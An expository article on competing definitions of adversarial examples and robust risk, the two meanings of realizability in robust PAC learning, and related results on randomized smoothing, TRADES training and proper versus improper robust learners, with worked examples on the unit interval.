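# Definitions of adversarial examples and the realizability assumption in robust learning

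## Three definitions of an adversarial example and two meanings of realizability

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list. Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" in 2013, in a paper on neural networks that recognise images. A network labelled a photograph of a school bus correctly, then labelled it an ostrich after a change too small for the eye to notice. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) traces the idea back to work on spam filters in the mid-2000s. Researchers call altering a trained classifier's inputs an evasion attack, as distinct from a poisoning attack, which tampers with the training data.

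"Answers wrongly" can mean that the classifier's answer on the altered input differs from its own answer on the original, from the correct label of the original, or from the correct label of the altered input. For the school bus, all three are "bus", so the choice of definition makes no difference. The choice matters when a small alteration can change the correct label. Gourdeau's example is a handwritten 3 that a little extra ink would turn into an 8. A classifier that answers "3" before the change and "8" after it is wrong under the first two definitions but right under the third.

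Papers often do not state precisely which definition of an adversarial example they use, as Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) remark in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*. The omission is harmless if the data satisfy an assumption called robust realizability, but can be quite misleading if they do not.

### Learning from random examples

Most theory of robust learning uses probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a framework that Valiant introduced in 1984. An unknown distribution produces pairs of an input x and a label y, where y is 0 or 1. A learner sees a random sample of these pairs and outputs a classifier h. The standard risk of h is the probability that h(x) differs from y on a fresh pair. For any distribution, the learner should achieve a risk within some small ε of the best it could hope for, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample.

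"The best that it could hope for" depends on the hypothesis class H, a set of candidate classifiers fixed in advance. H might contain every neural network of a given architecture, or only the thresholds on a line, each of which labels numbers at or above some point t as 1 and all others as 0.

A learner needs more examples when the class H is richer. Richness is usually measured by the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d, which is the size of the largest set of points that H can label in every possible way. Thresholds have d = 1 because a threshold can give a single point either label, but no threshold gives 1 to the left-hand point of a pair and 0 to the right-hand one. Straight-line boundaries in the plane have d = 3. In ordinary learning without an adversary, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to d.

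A proper learner must output a member of H, while an improper learner may output any classifier, such as a majority vote over several members of H that is not itself in H.

For every input x, a perturbation set U(x) contains the inputs that the adversary may substitute for x. For images, U(x) is often the set of pictures that differ from x by at most some small amount in each pixel. For strings of bits, it may be all strings that differ from x in at most a given number of positions. The original x always belongs to U(x), because the adversary may leave it unchanged. All the definitions below depend only on whether a damaging z exists in U(x). *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) points out that whether anyone could find such a z in reasonable time is a separate question.

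### The formulas and their names

Suppose that a function c, the target concept, gives every input its true label, including inputs that the data distribution never produces. Each definition of an adversarial example then yields a robust risk, the probability that a random input has an adversarial example in its perturbation set:

- prediction-change risk of h = Pr[ h(z) ≠ h(x) for some z in U(x) ]
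- label-based risk of h = Pr[ h(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x) ]
- target-based risk of h = Pr[ h(z) ≠ c(z) for some z in U(x) ]

If the labels are noise-free, then y = c(x), and the formulas differ only in whether they compare h(z) with h(x), c(x) or c(z).

The formulas also require different information. Prediction change requires only the classifier and some unlabelled inputs. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) describes this definition as independent of the ground truth. The label-based risk requires the label that came with x. The target-based risk requires the correct label of z, an input that the adversary created and nobody has labelled. Wang and colleagues call this risk typically not measurable for that reason.

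Diochnos and colleagues sorted the literature into these categories, calling them prediction change, corrupted instance (the label-based definition) and error region (the target-based one). The term "corrupted instance" fits a situation where the classifier receives a damaged copy of x and has to recover the original's label. The "error region" is the set of inputs on which h and c disagree, and the adversary tries to push x into it. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) calls the label-based risk "constant in the ball", because h has to be constant, and correct, throughout the ball of allowed perturbations around x. It calls the target-based risk "exact in the ball", because h has to match c exactly on that ball.

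The name of a quantity can be misleading about how a paper defines it. In *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) use "stability loss" for the label-based definition, which compares h(z) with the true label of x, although "stability" suggests comparing the classifier with itself. Wang and colleagues use "adversarial risk" for the label-based definition, whereas Diochnos and colleagues use it for all three definitions and take the target-based one as their default. Diochnos and colleagues also define "robustness" as the average distance the adversary has to move an input before the attack succeeds, not as a probability, so a high number is good.

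Papers disagree on which definition Szegedy and colleagues used in their 2013 paper. Diochnos and colleagues say it used prediction change. Balcan and colleagues cite it for a narrower notion, in which z must be misclassified and have the same true label as x. This same-label requirement also appears in other papers, without its own name. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) mentions it in a footnote as a more stringent definition found in the literature. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) includes it in the definition of "adversarial example" and gives a toy case in which robustness seems impossible for any classifier only if one counts an altered point that does not meet the requirement. Diochnos and colleagues describe a hybrid that requires h(z) to differ from both c(x) and c(z). With only two labels, the hybrid and the narrower notion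 are the same, since h(z) can differ from both c(x) and c(z) only if they are equal. With three or more labels, the two definitions can differ.

So the formula is the thing to look for in a paper.

### An example on the unit interval

Let the inputs be spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1. The true label is 1 for inputs of 0.5 or more and 0 for the rest, with no noise. The adversary may move an input by up to 0.05 in either direction, without leaving the interval. H is the class of thresholds, so it contains the target. The risks of three classifiers are as follows.

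| Classifier | Standard risk | Prediction-change risk | Label-based risk | Target-based risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target (threshold at 0.5) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Threshold at 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Always 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The adversary can move any x between 0.45 and 0.55 across 0.5, which flips the target's answer. The flipped answer differs from both the earlier answer and the original label, which accounts for the two entries of 0.10. The target-based risk is 0 because the flipped answer is correct for the new number, as the target's answers always are under a definition that compares them with the target itself.

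If the classifier's threshold moves to 0.52, the adversary can flip its answer for any x between 0.47 and 0.57, again a stretch of length 0.10. The label-based risk is also 0.10. Inputs below 0.5 have label 0, and the adversary can push those from 0.47 upwards past the threshold, which contributes 0.03. Inputs from 0.5 upwards have label 1, and the adversary can make the classifier answer 0 on those below 0.57, which contributes 0.07. The target-based risk is 0.12, because the classifier and target disagree between 0.5 and 0.52, and the adversary can reach this error region from anywhere between 0.45 and 0.57.

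The classifier that always answers 0 never changes its prediction, so its prediction-change risk is 0. It mislabels every input from 0.5 upwards, which is half of them. The adversary can also push inputs between 0.45 and 0.5 into this error region, so the target-based risk is 0.55.

The best classifier differs from column to column. The useless constant classifier has the lowest risk under prediction change, and the target has the lowest target-based risk. The target and the threshold at 0.52 tie for the lowest label-based risk. A short calculation shows that every threshold between 0.45 and 0.55 ties with them, because moving the threshold adds as many errors on one side of 0.5 as it removes on the other. There is no such tie under the target-based risk. Any threshold even slightly above 0.5 has a target-based risk of more than 0.10, because the adversary can move a tenth of all inputs into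 even the smallest error region.

The table also shows that either the label-based or the target-based risk can be larger. The label-based risk is higher for the target (0.10 against 0) but lower for the threshold at 0.52. Gourdeau and colleagues note that the two risks are incomparable in general.

The contrast is larger when robustness is measured as an average distance, as Diochnos and colleagues do. The adversary must move an input by 0.25 on average to change the target's prediction, but the target's target-based robustness is infinite because no move can produce an error. The threshold at 0.52 errs on only 2% of the inputs, yet its target-based robustness is about 0.24.

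### Target realizability and robust realizability

In ordinary learning theory, a problem is realizable if some classifier in H makes no errors. When there is an adversary, papers use the word "realizable" in two different senses.

Target realizability is the assumption that the labels come from a target concept c in H. Gourdeau uses "realizable" in this sense. The learner then knows that at least one classifier in its class, namely c, has a standard risk and a target-based risk of 0.

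Robust realizability requires H to contain classifiers whose label-based risk is 0 or arbitrarily close to 0. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, define their realizable setting this way and prove that an improper learner then needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning requires. *Robust Online Learning* (2026) extends the condition to learning from a stream of examples, requiring the infimum over H of the total adversarial loss on the stream to be 0.

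The agnostic setting makes neither assumption. The learner must achieve a risk within ε of the lowest risk that any classifier in H achieves, rather than a risk near 0. There may be no target function c, only a joint distribution of inputs and labels in which the same x can appear with both labels. The label-based formula still makes sense in this setting, as Gourdeau and colleagues note, but the target-based formula requires a c to be specified.

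Two papers can therefore both use the term "realizable setting" for quite different assumptions. Gourdeau addresses this in a footnote on terminology.

Target realizability does not imply robust realizability. The interval example has noise-free labels and a target inside H, yet no classifier, in H or outside it, has a label-based risk below 0.10. Each x in [0.4, 0.5) has true label 0, while its partner x + 0.1, which lies in [0.5, 0.6), has true label 1. The adversary can move both to their midpoint, x + 0.05. If a classifier outputs 1 there, the adversary succeeds on x, and if it outputs 0, the adversary succeeds on x + 0.1. The classifier therefore fails on at least one input in every pair. Because the pairs are matched by a shift of fixed length and the inputs are evenly spread, these failures occupy a total length of at least 0.10.

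This argument does not depend on the sample size, the learning algorithm or the choice of H, so neither more data nor a larger network would help.

The shortfall can be much larger than a tenth. Gourdeau and colleagues consider parity functions on strings of bits, which give label 1 or 0 according to whether the number of ones in certain chosen positions is odd or even. Flipping any one of the chosen bits reverses the label. If the adversary may flip a single bit, the true parity function, used as the classifier, has a label-based risk of 1, the worst possible. Under the uniform distribution, a constant classifier, which has learned nothing, has a risk of only 1/2. No classifier can do better, as we can see by pairing each string with the string that differs from it in one chosen position. The two labels are opposite and the adversary can turn either string into the other, so any classifier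 fails on at least one string of each pair and has a risk of at least 1/2. Gourdeau proves that, under the uniform distribution, the constant 0 also has a lower label-based risk than the true function for monotone conjunctions, which are rules that give label 1 only if all of certain bits are 1.

Robust realizability therefore constrains where the inputs lie as well as their labels. In Gourdeau and colleagues' geometric version, the region the adversary can reach from inputs with label 1 must not overlap the region it can reach from inputs with label 0. In the interval example, the two regions overlap between 0.45 and 0.55. *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (2021) uses this idea to define the admissible distributions. For each h in the class, it keeps only the points on which h has no robust loss when h's own outputs serve as the labels. For the threshold at 0.5, these are the numbers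 below 0.45 and those from 0.55 upwards, so distributions that put weight on the numbers in between are excluded for that threshold.

Suppose the inputs never fall between 0.4 and 0.6 and are evenly spread over the rest of the interval. The adversary can now push inputs with label 0 no higher than 0.45 and those with label 1 no lower than 0.55. A threshold at 0.5 has a label-based risk of 0, so the problem is robustly realizable.

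*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) distinguishes the assumption that some member of H fits the labels from the assumption that some predictor of any kind is robust, and notes that the member of H with zero standard risk may still have a positive robust loss. In the example of the interval with the gap, let H contain only the thresholds up to 0.42. The threshold at 0.42 labels every input correctly because no input falls between 0.4 and 0.6. But the adversary can push inputs between 0.37 and 0.4 across it, and these make up 0.0375 of the distribution (a length of 0.03 out of 0.8). No other member of H does better, so a robust classifier exists, but only outside H.

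### Why the definitions coincide under robust realizability

If some classifier h\* has a label-based risk of 0 and we use it as the target concept, then the label-based and target-based risks are equal for every classifier h, whether or not h is in the class.

Because h\* has zero label-based risk, all pairs (x, y) outside a set of probability 0 satisfy h\*(z) = y for every z in U(x). For any such pair and any z in U(x), h(z) differs from y exactly when it differs from h\*(z). The same choices of z therefore succeed for the adversary under the label-based and target-based definitions, so the two risks are equal.

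If H contains no perfect h\* but does contain classifiers with arbitrarily small label-based risk, we can use one with a small risk η as the target. The argument then holds for all but a fraction η of pairs, so the two risks of any h differ by at most η.

Diochnos and colleagues' condition for the agreement is "truth proximity", which requires that c(z) = c(x) for every z close to x. Taking h\* as the target ensures truth proximity on all inputs that matter. Balcan and colleagues similarly describe the robustly realizable case as one in which the perturbations do not change the true label of any training or test input. They connect it with the common assumption that the changes to an image are imperceptible to humans.

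Taking h\* as the target requires an assumption, because the data determine the target only where there are data. In the interval with the gap, thresholds at 0.5 and 0.42 agree on every input that the distribution produces, so no sample, however large, can distinguish them. If the true boundary is at 0.42, the classifier with its threshold at 0.5 has a label-based risk of 0 but a target-based risk of 0.0375, because the adversary can push inputs from just below 0.4 into the stretch between 0.42 and 0.5, which this classifier mislabels. Gourdeau and colleagues illustrate this situation with a target whose boundary runs through a region that the adversary can reach but that contains no data. Robust realizability guarantees that the definitions agree for some target consistent with the labels. Anyone who invokes truth proximity further assumes that this target is the true one.

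The prediction-change definition has a simpler relation to the label-based one, which doesn't depend on realizability. If h is right on the original input, then h(x) = y, so differing from h(x) is the same as differing from y. If h is wrong on the original input, x counts under the label-based definition even if the adversary leaves it unaltered, but it counts under prediction change only if h gives a different answer somewhere in U(x). The label-based risk therefore exceeds the prediction-change risk by the probability that h is wrong on x and gives the same answer throughout U(x). This excess is at most the standard risk. With robust realizability, and with h\* as the target, the same bound holds for the target-based risk. Under these assumptions, all three risks lie within one percentage point of each other for a classifier that mislabels 1% of unaltered inputs. The constant 0 on the interval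 with the gap reaches the bound: its standard risk is 0.50, its prediction-change risk is 0, and its other two risks are 0.50.

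## Comparing with the model's own prediction

The prediction-change definition makes robustness a property of the classifier alone, so anyone with the classifier and unlabelled inputs can estimate the risk. For each input x, they look for a z in U(x) that changes the prediction, or for a proof that none exists. The share of inputs for which they find such a z is a lower estimate of the risk, and the share for which they find no proof is an upper estimate.

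The definition also suits someone running a classifier. They receive an input z, which an adversary may have altered, and they have neither the original x nor a label. If the adversary can move an input by at most r, then x lies within r of z. So if h gives the same answer everywhere within r of z, that answer is also h(x). Without a label, they can't check whether the answer is correct, but if it is wrong, the adversary did not cause the mistake.

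### Stability certificates and randomized smoothing

A certificate is a proof that a model's prediction is constant around an input. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) treats certification as a yes-or-no test that does not use labels. A "yes" guarantees that no allowed perturbation changes the prediction. A "no" means only that the test could not establish this, so the prediction may still be constant, but the system should abstain. Wang and colleagues observe that measures of robustness at a single input are usually based on whether the prediction changes, while measures of accuracy over a whole dataset use labels.

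Proving anything about a large neural network is hard, because its decision boundary is too complicated to trace. Randomized smoothing avoids the problem by building a new classifier from the network. Given an input x, the smoothed classifier h adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every coordinate, passes the result to the original network, and outputs the label that the network would give most often over many such draws. Lecuyer and colleagues had already used this construction to prove robustness, but with a looser guarantee than the one that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved. Let p be the probability that the network gives the most common label under the noise, and q the probability of the runner-up. Then h gives the same answer at every point closer to x than

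R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

Distance here means straight-line (ℓ2) distance, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. With two labels, q = 1 − p, so the formula reduces to R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

The two-label proof considers the worst case among all networks consistent with p. Moving x shifts all its noisy copies by the same distance, and the probability of the most common label falls fastest if the network's boundary is a flat surface perpendicular to the move. In that case, the probability is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − distance/σ), which stays above one half until the distance reaches σΦ⁻¹(p). Since a network with that boundary is possible, p alone is not enough to certify a larger radius.

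In practice p has to be estimated. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence. Suppose σ = 0.5 and the network classifies 90,000 of the 100,000 copies as "bus". The lower bound on p is then about 0.897, and Φ⁻¹(0.897) is about 1.26, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.26 = 0.63. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, an adversary with this budget could change 100 pixel values by about 16 brightness levels out of 255 each. If the network had classified all 100,000 copies as "bus", the radius would have been about 1.9. That is the maximum for this σ and number of samples, and it rises very slowly as more samples are added.

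The formula holds however the network was trained, but the radius is useful only if the network classifies noisy images accurately. Images with heavy noise look unlike anything in an ordinary training set, so Cohen and colleagues add the same noise during training. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports the effect of noisy training on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. For one earlier method that uses uniform noise, certified accuracy at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 (ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates) is 69.8% with noisy training and 10.2% without, about the same as guessing.

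### Certified results in 2026

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly and that have a certified radius of at least r. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1 on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand categories. Their method was the only certified one feasible at that scale at the time.

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the state of the art for ℓ2 perturbations. A function has Lipschitz constant K if moving its input by some distance changes its output by at most K times that distance. If a two-label classifier predicts according to the sign of a score, and the score at x is 0.8, then no move shorter than 0.8/K can change the sign. Unlike randomized smoothing, this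 certificate is deterministic and needs no sampling. Proving a small bound on K is difficult because the standard method multiplies the constants of all the layers. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give K = 1,024, which makes the certified radius too small to be useful.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) holds the constant at 1 by using orthogonal matrices, which preserve distances, and replacing convolutions with shifts of the image features. Most earlier models of this kind had no more than 32 million parameters and improved little when made larger. LipNeXt has between one and two billion parameters on ImageNet, and Hu and colleagues report that it improves certified accuracy at radius 1 by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz models.

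Smoothing still takes a lot of computation. Zargarbashi and colleagues run a network 2,000 times per ImageNet image to certify a radius of only 0.14. For the same task, they list a deterministic method from 2023 that needs only one run, but its certified accuracy is 35.0%, compared with 56.08% for smoothing. The two results use different architectures. Much of the recent work on smoothing therefore tries to make it faster. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* replaces much of the sampling with a formula based on a linear approximation to the network near x. It reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and certification almost ten times as fast.

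Zargarbashi and colleagues gain speed by weakening the guarantee. They replace the slow certificate with a faster test, which in its simplest form checks whether the network's confidence exceeds a threshold. Detecting a change in prediction requires no labels, so they can use unlabelled inputs to set the threshold. They set it so that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs will both pass the test and have a prediction that the adversary has flipped. The faster test accepts 56.11% of images with 51 runs of the network each, whereas the full certificate accepts 70.06%. Because the 5% is an average over inputs, the method gives no guarantee for any particular input.

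The results for full smoothing also show how much stability and correctness can differ. The classifier has a certificate on 70.06% of images, but its certified accuracy is only 56.08%. On 14% of images, a fifth of those with a certificate, its prediction is provably stable but wrong.

### The constant classifier

The main objection to the prediction-change definition is based on an extreme case of this gap. As in the interval example, a constant classifier has a prediction-change risk of 0, whatever the data distribution and the perturbation sets. Wang and colleagues make the same objection to a measure of how often random noise changes a prediction, because a trivial network that always makes the same incorrect prediction gets a perfect score.

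The objection also makes realizability trivial under this definition. Label-based robust realizability is a substantial assumption, which even the simple interval example violates. The corresponding assumption for prediction change would be that H contains a classifier with a prediction-change risk of 0. Any class with a constant classifier meets this assumption whatever the data, so it gives no information about whether the problem is learnable.

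Certificates have the same problem. Cohen and colleagues note that the radius in their formula goes to infinity only as p approaches 1, and that p can equal 1 only if the network gives the same label almost everywhere. More noise also gives larger radii but lowers accuracy. Their ImageNet classifiers have a standard accuracy of 67% at noise level σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.

Classifiers that aren't constant can benefit too. Diochnos and colleagues calculate the average number of bits that an adversary must flip to change the prediction of a monotone conjunction. For a conjunction that requires k bits to be 1, the average under the uniform distribution is k/2 + 2⁻ᵏ. This formula doesn't depend on the target, so adding irrelevant bits to a rule that already has two or more always makes it look more robust. If the true rule uses two bits, it scores 1.25. A learner that keeps those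 two and wrongly adds eighteen others scores about 10, even though its rule almost always answers 0 and is wrong on a quarter of inputs. The adversary never needs to flip more than three bits to reach an input that this rule mislabels. Diochnos and colleagues find that a standard learning algorithm, which starts with every bit in the rule and removes those that the examples contradict, often produces such oversized rules.

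### Adding the standard risk

Defenders of prediction change can answer that nobody should use it alone. Stability and accuracy are separate properties, and one can measure both. The answer has a precise form, because the label-based risk splits exactly into a part for each:

label-based risk of h = Pr[ h(x) ≠ y ] + Pr[ h(x) = y, and h(z) ≠ h(x) for some z in U(x) ]

This follows from the earlier comparison of the two definitions. The adversary succeeds on every input that h mislabels, even without altering it, and the probability of such an input is the standard risk. On inputs that h labels correctly, the adversary succeeds exactly when it can change the prediction.

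Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call the second term the boundary error, since it counts correctly classified inputs that lie close to the classifier's decision boundary. *THAT* (2021) omits the condition that h is right on x. It describes the boundary risk as the probability that some point near x gets a different label from x, which is the whole prediction-change risk. The sum then double-counts any input that is both misclassified and unstable. For the threshold at 0.52 in the interval example, the correct split is 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.10, while this description gives 0.12.

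The loose version is still useful as an upper bound on the label-based risk, because the two risks it adds need different data. Estimating the standard risk requires labelled inputs, but the prediction-change risk can be estimated from unlabelled ones, so someone with a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones can use both.

The combined measure penalizes the constant classifier, which has a boundary error of 0 but the same standard risk as guessing. However, this measure is the label-based risk, so it counts a changed prediction as an error even where the true label has also changed.

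### The TRADES training objective

Zhang and colleagues turned the split into a training method called TRADES. Let the labels be −1 and +1, and let the network produce a score s(x) whose sign is its prediction. Training cannot minimize the number of errors directly, because the count jumps as the network's parameters change and gives no direction for improvement. So TRADES uses a smoother penalty φ, for example φ(t) = max(1 − t, 0), which is large when t is negative. It minimizes the average over the training data of

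φ( s(x)·y ) + max over z in U(x) of φ( s(x)·s(z)/λ )

The first term penalizes ordinary errors, because s(x)·y is negative when the prediction on x is wrong. The second term penalizes instability, because s(x)·s(z) is negative when the prediction changes between x and z. With the penalty given above, each term is at least 1 whenever the error it penalizes occurs, so the total is an upper bound on the label-based risk. The usual form of adversarial training has a single term, φ(s(z)·y), which compares the score at the worst z directly with the label. Zhang and colleagues point out that unlabelled data can help to estimate the second term of TRADES, because it does not contain y.

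For each training image, the method searches for a bad z by taking small steps that increase the second term, then adjusts the network to reduce both terms. The search starts from a slightly shifted copy of x because comparing x with itself gives no direction in which to move. With more than two labels, the method compares the probabilities the network assigns to all the labels at x and z, and 1/λ becomes a weight on the second term.

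Raising this weight buys stability with accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained networks with different weights on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and attacked them with a gradient-based search:

| Weight 1/λ | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, attacked | MNIST, unaltered | MNIST, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 99.41% | 91.09% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 99.28% | 94.75% |
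| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 99.16% | 95.65% |

On CIFAR-10, raising the weight from its lowest value to its highest nearly doubles accuracy under attack but lowers accuracy on unaltered images by almost ten points. On MNIST, accuracy on unaltered images falls by a quarter of a point. The accuracies under attack are not certified, so a stronger attack could lower them. With a larger network and a weight of 6, TRADES reached 56.61% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 47.04% for the best-known earlier method. Its accuracy on unaltered images was lower, at 84.92% compared with 87.30%.

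To show the effect of the weight on stability, Zhang and colleagues divide the interval from 0 to 1 into stripes as wide as the adversary's reach, with alternating labels. The classifier that labels every stripe correctly has a standard risk of 0, but its boundary error is 1 because the adversary can push any input into a neighbouring stripe. The constant classifier has a standard risk of 1/2 and a boundary error of 0. The TRADES objective favours the correct classifier as the weight on stability goes to 0, and the constant one as the weight grows without limit. Pairing stability with accuracy therefore rules out the constant classifier only if accuracy has enough weight. Even equal weights favour the constant classifier here, because its two errors add up to 1/2, compared with 1 for the correct classifier.

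### A limit on stability for Gaussian data

Because prediction change does not involve the true labels, a theorem about it can cover every classifier for every labelling at once. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, prove one for data that come from a generative model. The model draws a vector of d independent standard normal numbers and turns it into an image by a function with Lipschitz constant L. If the classifier gives no label to more than half of the images, then the share of images whose prediction an adversary can change by moving them a distance of at most η is at least

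1 − √(π/2) · exp( −(η/L)²/2 )

At η = 2L this is 0.83. To judge whether 2L is a small distance, Fawzi and colleagues scale the images so that their average length is at least √(d − 1). With L = 1 and d = 10,000, the adversary moves an image of length about 100 by a distance of 2.

The proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If a region contains half of the probability, the points in it or within distance t of it contain at least Φ(t), which is 0.977 for t = 2. The minimum is reached when the region is a half-space, with a flat boundary through the centre. So when any boundary splits the probability in half, nearly everything on one side is close to the other. A flat boundary is the most stable way to divide the vectors into two equal classes, but even then, if the generator preserves distances exactly, 95% of images are within distance 2 of a change of class.

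The result depends on the condition that no label covers more than half of the images. Fawzi and colleagues' more general formula drops this condition, and it gives 0 for a constant classifier because no perturbation can change that classifier's prediction.

As Diochnos and colleagues remark, the theorem does not show that any of these changed predictions are mistakes. It applies to every sufficiently balanced classifier, which may include the target concept itself. Suppose that the true label is 1 when the first of the d numbers is positive and 0 otherwise, and that the generator preserves distances. Then the target's prediction changes within a distance of 2 for 95% of images, but it is always correct because the true label changes too.

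At this distance, the theorem does rule out robust realizability for balanced labels. A classifier with a label-based risk near 0 would be right on almost all inputs, so its predictions would be about as balanced as the labels. By the theorem, its prediction-change risk would then be about 0.83 or more. The label-based risk is never lower than the prediction-change risk, so it could not be near 0.

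Fawzi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to people. If a smooth generator with many dimensions describes natural images, then some small changes also alter a person's judgement, so if human vision withstands all small changes, no such generator describes natural images. They say that changes which alter a person's judgement "fool humans", but that is apt only if something other than human judgement determines the true label. If human judgement determines it, a change that alters the judgement also alters the correct answer.

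## Comparing with the given label

Under the label-based definition, a learner can calculate the loss of a classifier h on any training example because it has x, y and U(x). The loss is 1 if h predicts a label other than y anywhere in U(x), and 0 otherwise. Calculating it doesn't require labels for altered inputs, as the target-based risk does. The loss also counts cases where h gives the same wrong answer throughout U(x), which the prediction-change definition does not.

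In return, the definition assumes that every z in U(x) should have the label y. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) treats this as knowledge the user brings to the problem, like the choice of H. For example, someone who lets U(x) contain all pictures that differ from x in a few pixels assumes that changing a few pixels cannot change what a picture shows. Under robust realizability, the data never contradict this assumption. Suppose from here on that H contains a classifier h\* with a label-based risk of 0, and let "robust risk" mean the label-based risk.

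### Adversarial training and its idealized form

Adversarial training, the usual way to train a robust network, works directly on the label-based loss. Like TRADES, it alternates between searching for a z in U(x) and adjusting the network, but it looks for the z with the highest penalty for an answer other than y and reduces only that penalty. Hanneke and Shaeiri say it has arguably been the most successful existing defence in practice.

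Theorists study an idealized version called robust empirical risk minimization (robust ERM), which chooses the classifier in H with the fewest robust errors on the training sample. Adversarial training approximates this, because it replaces the count of errors with a penalty and may not find the worst z or the best network parameters. Under robust realizability, h\* makes no robust errors on the sample, so the classifier robust ERM chooses makes none either.

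Without an adversary, any classifier from H that makes no errors on a large enough sample is likely to have a low standard risk. The sample size needed is d/ε up to a logarithmic factor. Experiments gave an early reason to doubt that the same holds under attack. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 until it fitted the whole training set even under attack. On test images its accuracy under attack was 47%, about 50 points below its training accuracy. On MNIST the gap was small, with about 90% accuracy under attack.

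### A class that defeats every proper learner

Fitting the sample works in ordinary learning because of uniform convergence. For a large sample, the error rate on the sample is close to the true risk for all classifiers in H at once. This holds because the sets of examples on which the classifiers err have the same VC dimension as H. With an adversary, the relevant sets contain the examples on which h errs somewhere in U(x). *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) shows that the VC dimension of these sets can be arbitrarily high even when H has VC dimension 1, and uses this to show that every proper learner can fail.

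The smallest version of their construction has three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, far enough apart that their perturbation sets do not overlap. All three have label 1. The construction also uses one other point from each perturbation set: z₁, z₂ and z₃. The class H contains three classifiers. The classifier h₁ outputs 0 at z₁ and 1 everywhere else, and h₂ and h₃ do the same at z₂ and z₃. Each classifier labels all three inputs correctly but has a robust error on one of them. H has VC dimension 1, because no classifier outputs 0 at two points.

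Suppose the data is spread evenly over two of the three inputs, and the learner does not know which two. If they are x₁ and x₂, h₃ has a robust risk of 0, so the problem is robustly realizable. If the learner sees one example, x₁, it should avoid h₁, but it cannot tell whether the other input is x₂ or x₃. If it guesses wrongly, its classifier fails on half of the data, so its expected robust risk is 1/4.

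With a few more examples, the learner would see the second input. To defeat a learner with m examples, Montasser and colleagues use 3m inputs and one classifier for every way of choosing m of them. Each classifier outputs 0 at one point in the perturbation set of each of its m chosen inputs, and 1 elsewhere. No two classifiers output 0 at the same point. The VC dimension is still 1 because two points where the same classifier outputs 0 always get the same label, and two points where different classifiers output 0 never both get 0.

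The data are now spread evenly over 2m of the inputs, and the classifier that fails on the other m has a robust risk of 0. A learner with m examples has seen at most m of the inputs that occur. Any member of H it outputs fails on m inputs, and each unseen input has at least an even chance of being one that occurs. The output therefore fails, on average, on at least m/2 of the 2m inputs, which gives an average robust risk of at least 1/4. So for at least one of these distributions, the robust risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

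This argument applies to every proper learner because it assumes only that the learner's output belongs to H. To cover all sample sizes with a single class, Montasser and colleagues place one such construction for each sample size m in the same space, far apart from one another. Each classifier outputs 0 at the original inputs of every construction except its own, so a learner gains nothing by choosing a classifier from the wrong construction. The combined class has VC dimension 1, but no sample size is large enough for every distribution.

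An improper learner can avoid this problem by outputting a majority vote. At any altered point, at most one classifier in a construction outputs 0, so a majority vote of any three of them outputs 1 throughout that construction. In the three-input version, the vote of h₁, h₂ and h₃ has a robust risk of 0 whichever two inputs occur. A proper learner cannot output this vote because H does not contain it.

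The construction allows ordinary balls as perturbation sets, but its classifiers give wrong answers at scattered single points. Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance*, obtain the same failure with linear classifiers, using more unusual perturbation sets. Their H contains the linear classifiers whose boundaries pass within some distance W of the origin. They cut a sphere of radius slightly above W into patches, one for each way of choosing m of 3m inputs, and let U(x) consist of all the patches whose choice includes x. Every allowed boundary leaves part of some patch on the wrong side, so every classifier in H fails on at least the m inputs chosen for that patch.

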